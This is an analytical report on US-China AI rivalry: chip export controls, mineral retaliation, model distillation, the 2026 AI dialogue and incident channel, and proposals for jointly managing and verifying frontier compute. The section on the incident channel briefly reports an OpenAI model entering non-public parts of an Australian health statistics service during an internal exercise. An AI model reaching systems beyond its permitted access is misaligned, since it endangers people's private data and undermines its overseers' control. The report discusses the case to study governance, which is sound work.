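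The companies' conduct in 2026 supports part of each argument. OpenAI and Anthropic paused without a treaty, an exemption or a promise from anyone, and Anthropic paused once without an incident prompting it, so competition does not make all restraint impossible. But they gave up only weeks, and Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can lose weeks and still be near the front, and it can end its pause whenever a rival comes too close. A joint limit would have to hold even when one company believes it is losing.

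## US-China rivalry over chips, minerals and models, and the talks of 2026

American AI companies often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down for long, so how much they can hold back depends partly on the two governments. In one week of November 2026, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips, China threatened to retaliate, and the two countries' presidents met and praised each other.

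### Four years of restrictions

The US Commerce Department issued its first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022, requiring companies to get a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls a year later. The bureau wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that they were meant to restrict China's ability to modernise its military.

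| Date | Move | Did it answer the other side? | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | No | Rose |
| July 2023 | China requires licences to export gallium and germanium | Probably | Rose |
| October 2023 | US extends its controls to weaker chips | No, it closed a gap | Rose |
| October 2023 | China requires licences to export graphite | Probably | Rose |
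| December 2024 | US restricts high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | No, it closed more gaps | Rose |
| December 2024 | China bans gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Yes | Rose |
| April 2025 | China restricts seven rare earths | Yes, mainly US tariffs | Rose |
| April 2025 | US stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Unclear | Rose |
| May to July 2025 | Both cut tariffs, and the US allows H20 sales again | Yes, as a bargain | Fell |
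| September 2025 | US extends restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | No, it closed a gap | Rose |
| October 2025 | China extends rare-earth controls to some goods made abroad | Probably | Rose |
| November 2025 | Both suspend their latest measures for a year | Yes, as a bargain | Fell |
| January 2026 | US starts to consider some chip sales to China case by case | Partly | Fell |
| September 2026 | US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of copying models | Yes, but the conduct of companies | Rose |
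| September 2026 | The presidents extend the truce and agree to talks on AI | Yes, as a bargain | Levelled |
| November 2026 | US restricts chips in foreign data centres that Chinese firms use | No, it closed a gap | Rose |

China announced several of its mineral restrictions within days of foreign limits on chip technology. It announced the gallium and germanium licences three days after the Netherlands, under American pressure, limited sales of chipmaking machines. It announced the graphite licences three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. The ban of December 2024 came a day after the United States announced the package that includes the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Timing alone does not prove retaliation, because such rules take months to draft, and China restricted antimony in August 2024 without so clear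 a trigger. But a government can draft a rule in advance and wait for an occasion to use it.

Most of the American chip rules closed gaps in earlier ones. Nvidia had designed chips that fell just under the 2022 limits, so the 2023 rule lowered them. Chinese companies could also buy or rent chips abroad. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added controls on chips worldwide and on the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirements also cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to a law firm's summary, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). The naval treaties similarly shifted competition to what they did not limit.

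Writers disagree about what provoked China's rare-earth controls of April 2025. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes them to American tariffs. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, treats them as retaliation for American technology controls. The dates support the tariff explanation, since China acted two days after President Trump announced the tariffs and before the United States stopped H20 chip sales. Resentment over chips may still have influenced China's decision to retaliate by restricting minerals.

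Neither government has publicly gone beyond economic retaliation to sabotage or force over AI.

### Dependence as leverage

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with earlier US export limits. The United States stopped its sale in April 2025 but allowed it again in July, after China's rare-earth controls had disrupted carmakers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal over rare-earth magnets, so China had in effect traded minerals for chips. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying H20s, citing security risks, though they probably also wanted those companies to use Chinese chips rather than depend on American ones.

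The next exchange of restrictions was faster. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced that companies would need its permission to export some foreign-made goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but on 30 October he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the American rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and China suspended its October rules for the same period.

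The truce covered tariffs and the newest restrictions. The chip controls of 2022 to 2024 and the rare-earth licensing rules of April 2025 stayed in force, so tension fell from its peak but remained above its pre-2022 level. It fell a little further in January 2026, when the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review.

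Mutual dependence is a good explanation for both the escalation and the truce. Each side could hurt the other badly, so each had a reason to threaten and a reason to settle. Trump also wanted a trade deal and larger farm exports, which may have mattered as much. Both sides are finding substitutes for what the other supplies, which may weaken the truce. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. In November 2026, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson responded by criticising closed and exclusive circles.

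The truce was tested on 16 November when, as Trump set off for China, the United States issued a rule to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that the rule also requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to get licences for such chips. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

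The main causes of the rule seem to have been within the US. According to Reuters, the Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. But Trump often makes threats over technology before meeting Xi, so the rule may also have been a bargaining move. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over chip sales and was preparing for a Chinese response.

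China at first responded only with statements. Its Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures only if the United States persisted. Two days later the presidents met as planned.

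### Copied models and the size of the lead

Chip controls do not stop a company from learning from a rival's model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs only access to the stronger model, not a copy of its weights. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

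Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic place restrictions on using their models to build competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

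Figures from late 2026 still show a much narrower gap between the US and China in models than in compute. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that the Inner Mongolia site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

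China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger one in cybersecurity. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the full gap may be wider.

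A three-month lead would give the United States little room to slow down alone. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, the United States would need a lead four to eight times as long to take the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for without falling behind.

But Chinese developers might not keep up their pace during an American pause, because those that rely on distillation would have less to copy, like the follower in Gan's model. American officials who stress distillation therefore have an argument for restraint as well as for tighter controls. If distillation is as important as they say, a pause would slow China too, and the United States would give up less by pausing than the size of its lead suggests. If Chinese developers have closed the gap mainly through their own research, a pause without China would be much riskier.

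Distillation also gives China some of the access it would get from Stafford and Trager's bargain, without requiring it to promise restraint. If American companies managed to block distillation, the US government could offer that access in negotiations.

US and Chinese AI systems are nearly equal in capability, which makes a mutual pause easier in Roussel and colleagues' model, but the gap in compute makes it harder to agree on limits for chips. Compute may also matter more if AI systems come to do most AI research, because the country with more chips could run more of these AI researchers.

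### Whether "arms race" is the right picture

Some critics reject the idea that the two countries are racing towards the same goal. The Cairo Review's essay argues that American officials brought the race about by acting on a belief that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate. It says they took controls on compute, which some researchers had proposed to prevent anyone from misusing AI, and used them against China. The essay also argues that China's leading developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to its military, and that the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars.

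It also warns that the belief is dangerous even if false. A government that expects its rival to reach AGI first may consider attacking the rival's data centres. China might also move against Taiwan, where the American companies' most advanced chips are made, when it otherwise would not have. Mueller gave a similar warning about attacks based on mistaken beliefs.

The essay predicted that American policy would continue to prevent progress on international AI safety. That prediction is weaker because the two governments agreed to talks on AI in September 2026 with most of the chip controls still in force. Supporters of the controls can also reply that their stated purpose is to limit China's military, which would be a reason not to sell China advanced chips even if nobody were racing to build AGI.

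Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, objects instead that the picture contains only two players. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents that nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union, produced over a decade. They expected the bodies to split along geopolitical lines but found their priorities converging, although their methods differed. On transparency, for instance, the Asia-Pacific group APEC relies on officials to approve a system before its use, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects decisions about them. Turobov argues that governments can cooperate by recognising such methods as equivalent, without adopting the same rules.

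His evidence shows more international cooperation on AI than the US-China rivalry suggests. But most of it concerns matters such as data protection, jobs and accountability, and does not limit how fast anyone trains more capable models. Documents also record what governments say they want, which may differ from what they do.

Both critics are right that the two countries want different things from AI. Turobov observes that Washington measures leadership by computing power and the performance of its best models, while Beijing measures it by how widely it puts AI to use. A country that mainly wants to spread AI through its economy loses less by agreeing to slow development of the most advanced models. But even a partly wrong picture of the rivalry can affect policy, since each government responds to what it thinks the other is doing.

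### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments began to discuss AI as part of their trade talks. On 20 September 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in New York, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their teams talked about AI. Xi visited Washington later that week. The two sides extended the trade truce by two months, agreed to improve crisis communication between their militaries, and set up a dialogue on AI.

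*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" intended "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". SI is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese statement uses "AI" instead. Both governments also announced "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026".

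On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of AI. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the agreement did not list these topics.

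It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. A Chinese spokesperson would not give a date when asked on 8 October, and EconoTimes reported on 17 November that neither government had announced one. Trump and Xi discussed AI for part of their hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but the article mentions no separate session on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a more substantial result. The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Xinhua's account, so it may describe a general sentiment rather than a commitment.

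The governments have also not said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no sign that the model had seen patients' records. One government might consider this a minor error by a company and another an early sign of a loss of control.

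Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack (cited in EconoTimes). An alert could prevent that mistake, but only if the company told its government in time. That is in doubt because OpenAI was slow to discover its role in the Hugging Face breach.

A Chinese list of topics for the November dialogue went further than the public agreement. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. It suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a serious risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what to do when one side fails to report. The last item would be the hardest to settle because it would turn an exchange of information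 into an obligation.

### How far the governments want to go

The United States wants the talks to stay limited. Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China, at least in public, favors global governance. Its Foreign Ministry said two days after the summit that it would keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. China could therefore see the channel as a first step even if the United States wants to go no further.

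Trump's position shifted during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Less than two weeks later he agreed to the incident channel, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. On 4 October the Washington Examiner reported that he had created a task force on AI under his director of national intelligence (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November, the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

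His tone changed more than his condition that the United States stay ahead. A leader with that condition might accept a limit that bound China equally, but would have little reason to accept one that bound only American companies. The condition also makes verification more important.

The relationship depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" they would never have a problem. That is a weak guarantee for a state worried about what its rival will do in ten years. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the working groups and military contacts were an attempt to make the stability more durable.

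For now the two governments have agreed to share information about AI, which is the least demanding form of shared management. They have put no chips, minerals or models under common control, and a joint laboratory is not on the public agenda. An incident channel can reduce the danger of a mistaken attack, but it does not ease the fear of a state that correctly believes it is falling behind. That fear depends more on chips and minerals, which remain subject to trade bargaining under a truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

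## Proposals for managing AI jointly, and what they would need

Some researchers want the United States and China to share laboratories, chips or control over both, which would go well beyond exchanging information about AI. None of the institutions they propose exists.

### Four designs

| Design | What the parties pool | Who decides | How a party could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeek | Researchers, methods, public money and chips | Not specified | Not specified |
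| Multinational AGI Consortium | All development of advanced AI | One international body | The other members would forbid it to continue alone |
| Plan A | Control over new chips, and knowledge of all chips and AI research | Each government regulates its own companies, and they bargain over common limits | It could leave, but would lose the computing power built since the deal |
| Matchmaker | Whatever two developers agree to share | The developers, one deal at a time | It stops making deals |

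*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and suggests calling the result OpenSeek. Goldstein and Salib think disarmament would not work for AI, because a country that gave up advanced AI would also give up new medicines and economic growth. Since a finished model costs almost nothing to copy, the leading country could in principle end the race by giving its rival a copy. But either country might share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

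A joint laboratory solves this problem only while it is the best in the world. Both governments would therefore put their AI spending into it and give it the world's largest stock of chips. Each country would adapt its own copy of the laboratory's model, and the two would get roughly equal shares of the chips that run the copies. Goldstein and Salib do not say who would run the laboratory or who would keep the chips if a government withdrew. The Coal and Steel Community needed a treaty and a common executive even though it only regulated a market.

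The Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, much as the Baruch Plan would have given one authority all dangerous atomic work. Its members would ban such development everywhere else but allow narrower AI systems. In a later version of the idea, an international body would hold most frontier compute in a few secured sites. If enough members agreed, perhaps 30%, they could switch off the chips remotely. The sites would be far from cities, so that a state could destroy one as a last resort.

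Some plans for a joint project leave China out. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is modelled on Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, four other English-speaking countries, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would invest in the project, share its returns and ban frontier training outside it. This would end the race among allies but might make China more afraid of losing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead proposes a research partnership among "bridge powers", which would build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty and security.

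The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, published the most detailed plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan tells a story of how this could happen, which the project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains the central deal. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both could inspect.

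Under Plan A, companies would continue to train and sell models, but only below a ceiling on capability that both countries would raise at the same rate. Capability would stop rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts, and those systems would be used to work on alignment. Developers would publish their research methods. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, say there would be no single global regulator. Plan A would therefore share control of chips and knowledge of research, but not ownership of the models.

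### Paying for the danger that cooperation adds

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a scheme that needs no treaty. A neutral matchmaker would find developers that could profit from sharing chips, data or discoveries, charge them a fee for each deal, and spend the money on alignment research. Developers that met through the matchmaker and then dealt with each other directly would lose access to later deals.

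The fee is necessary because cooperation makes developers more capable and so brings deployment closer. Kapelko builds on an earlier model with a "Suicide Region", in which a developer deploys at an expected loss because being second would be worse. Suppose that second place is worth 20% of the prize, deploying costs 1, a disaster costs each developer 10, and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. If the prize is worth 3, the first developer to deploy can expect to lose 1.08 and the second 1.52. In this example, the region covers prizes worth between about 2.1 and 4.7, and it disappears if the chance of safety reaches about 97%.

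Kapelko proves that the fees can eventually remove the trap, but only if the research they fund does little to make models more capable. In the stricter version of the model, if that research adds to capability at all, ever more deals make matters worse. The fee must also be high enough to cover the added danger but low enough that developers still profit from the deal. Kapelko expects large developers to gain far more than any reasonable fee, but if a disaster would be very costly, a fee that covers the danger might leave them no reason to cooperate.

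### What inspectors could count

Plan A and the consortium depend on each party knowing where its rival's chips are and what they are used for, and OpenSeek's members would need to know that neither secretly had a better laboratory. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that verification could cover how a developer trained a model, what safety tests it ran, what the model can do and how much compute it uses. Counting chips helps mainly with verifying compute.

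*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides oversight of AI chips into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones and preventing misuse of those inspectors already know about. New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre.

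Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but has matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings. They expect investigators to trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million (5%) unaccounted for. Plan A estimates that this could be reduced to 1.5%. Its figure is lower partly because it assumes access to chip companies' customer records, which a treaty could require.

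Large data centres are visible from space. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The coolers for 1,000 chips resemble those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although intelligence agencies may be able to see more than public researchers can.

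Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, so inspectors have to look for ever smaller sites. Satellites and chip registries cannot detect these improvements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous development instead of pooling it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the agreement would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Satellites could not find a site that small, so the agreement would have to rely on chip records, informants and inspections.

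### How ready the tools are

| What the parties want to know | Method | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a declared site holds | Visits by inspectors | Ready, but intrusive |
| Where a particular chip is | Timing its replies to trusted servers | New, but not intrusive |
| Whether chips are training a model | Power and network readings | Ready if the owner cooperates |
| Whether a site does only permitted work | Recording its data traffic and rerunning samples | In development |
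| How much a chip has computed | A tamper-resistant meter on the chip | No working prototype |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in a building and install cameras to make sure none left. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within four milliseconds of the server's request must be within 600 kilometres of the server.

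Finding out what a chip is doing is hard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 tools and found that those most needed for treaties were the least mature. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters were designed for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Chip-making may become less concentrated in that time, which would make new chips harder to control.

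*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another approach, which does not require chips that both sides trust. Devices record a data centre's network traffic, and separate computers with no outside connection rerun a random sample of the work. A small sample can be enough, since rerunning one computation in every 1,000 gives inspectors a 99% chance of catching a cheat who runs 5,000 forbidden ones.

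*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the recording step but does not address hidden sites. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's monitoring technology would add only 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. *Introducing Plan A* expects the technology to take one or two years, which looks optimistic. *Fides*, which describes an open-source prototype of one such device, reports that the hardware company Amodo Design rated only four of the 17 necessary engineering tasks as active, and most of the others as not started or not on track.

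### A breakout example

Suppose that countries A and B each own 1 million AI chips. Each puts 800,000 of them in a joint site and keeps 200,000 at home, so the site has 1.6 million chips. The joint site can train the next frontier model in three months, which is 4.8 million chip-months of work. Suppose also that doubling the number of chips halves the training time. These numbers are invented.

If A secretly trains the model on its home chips, it needs 24 months. Suppose that B's inspectors visit every six months and B takes three more months to respond. B can then act within nine months at the latest, when A has done less than 40% of the work, so this kind of cheating would probably fail. But if better methods double what each chip can do every year, A needs only about 15 months.

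Now suppose the joint site is on A's territory and A seizes it. B finds out at once, but A has 1.8 million chips and can finish in less than three months, while B would need 24. Without an agreement, each would have needed 4.8 months. Because B pooled its chips, it is at a nine-to-one disadvantage instead of even with A. A would also capture the site's newest finished model, which it could use immediately.

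| What happens | Months A needs | Months B needs |
|---|---|---|
| There is no agreement | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| A trains secretly at home | 24 | 24 |
| A seizes the joint site | 2.7 | 24 |
| A seizes it, but B disables 90% of its chips | 13.3 | 24 |
| Each country holds half the site and seizes its half | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| A third country holds the site and shuts it down | 24 | 24 |

Splitting the site protects B but lets each country return to racing whenever it wants. Plan A instead relies on destroying chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes remote switches that would let each side disable the other's new chips. The United States might also build data centres in Mongolia and China might build some in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without attacking its rival's homeland. Building abroad works only if the host country can resist pressure from both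 sides.

If both countries kept the same percentage of their chips at home, the one with more chips would have an advantage. The United States has added about seven times as much compute as China since 2022. If A had the same lead over B, with 1.75 million chips to B's 250,000, A could train the model on the 20% it kept at home in about 14 months, while B would need eight years. B would be safer if both kept the same number of chips at home.

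The example also shows why estimates of how long a project using hidden chips would take are uncertain. With today's methods, 1.5% of A's chips would take about 27 years to train the model, but they would take only a little over four if each chip's useful output doubled every year. *Introducing Plan A* reports that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate is for superintelligence, not a single model, but it too must depend heavily on how quickly algorithms improve and how much a secret project can learn from published research.

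### Why the leader might refuse

The leading country gives up the most in any equal arrangement. If OpenSeek's equal split covered all the chips that the United States and China have added since 2022, the United States would hand over about 43% of its share. A bargain that trades older technology for restraint would at least let the leading country stay ahead.

Goldstein and Salib reply that all a country gives up for peace is a chance to rule the world. That will not persuade a government that sees its lead as protection against China. Kokotajlo and *The Manhattan Trap* argue more convincingly that superintelligence also threatens the country that builds it, far more than nuclear weapons do. A government that believed this would have reason to accept joint management even while it was ahead.

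Plan A assumes that China would join because it is behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, doubts that China sees itself as behind, since it leads in batteries, robots and electricity and may expect to catch up in AI. Kokotajlo concedes that this would weaken the argument that China would agree, but says it would give the United States more reason to want a deal. A deal may therefore be easiest to reach while neither country is sure it would win.

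### Who would control the controllers

A body with most of the world's frontier compute could become more dangerous than the rivals it was meant to restrain, especially if one government or faction captured it. Letting a minority of members switch off its chips would guard against that, but the minority could then threaten a shutdown whenever it wanted a concession. Plan A reduces the danger of concentrated power by leaving AI with many companies in several countries.

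But monitoring creates another kind of concentrated power. The critique notes that Plan A would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI. The plan would allow at most 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power for services that guarantee not to keep users' data, and up to 100 billion for services without that guarantee. Kokotajlo replies that a race would leave surveillance powers in even fewer hands, and that Plan A could work with a much larger share of computing power for services that don't keep data. That is a reasonable defence of Plan A against the alternatives, but nothing in the plan would force the two governments to respect privacy.

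The critique also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree. Kokotajlo says his team chose to leave the rules loose and would welcome a better proposal. But each country would be giving its rival the power to wreck much of its economy, so both would probably want to settle the rules before signing.

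Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that making data centres deliberately vulnerable may invite seizure or a first strike. Mazarr makes a similar objection to MAIM. False alarms are also more likely than with nuclear weapons, because radar can detect a missile launch, while experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous.

### Whether sharing would speed up the race

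Cooperation could make AI advance faster, as Kapelko acknowledges. OpenSeek, a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek, would combine two governments' money with some of the best researchers in both countries, and Goldstein and Salib welcome the exchange of secrets between the two sides. They expect the laboratory to be more careful because it would have no rival to beat. That depends on whether other developers remain close behind, since Google, Anthropic and Alibaba would be outside the merger.

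Plan A's open research would help outsiders spot dangerous methods, a benefit that *Total research transparency would be nice* also stresses. It would also help weaker developers catch up, which Kokotajlo considers an advantage because it prevents a monopoly. But if the deal collapsed, more developers would be close to superintelligence than before, and they might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as at the start. Plan A would destroy the new chips for that reason, but people would still have the knowledge they had gained.

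### Consent to inspections

Tools for checking a rival's chips are useless if governments don't allow their use. Chatham House thinks neither power would accept an enforceable agreement now, and suggests that lasting AI governance may come only after a crisis. *Plan A* puts the chance of its plan, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. *Introducing Plan A* argues that governments in a crisis tend to adopt plans that already exist, so it is worth preparing one even if nobody would accept it today.

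Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects the American rules to slow Chinese developers too. This plan would require no foreign inspectors at the start.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests another way to begin without a treaty. The United States could use location checks and inspections to enforce its export controls, and learn which of these methods might work for a later agreement. But China may be reluctant to trust equipment that the United States first used to keep chips from it.
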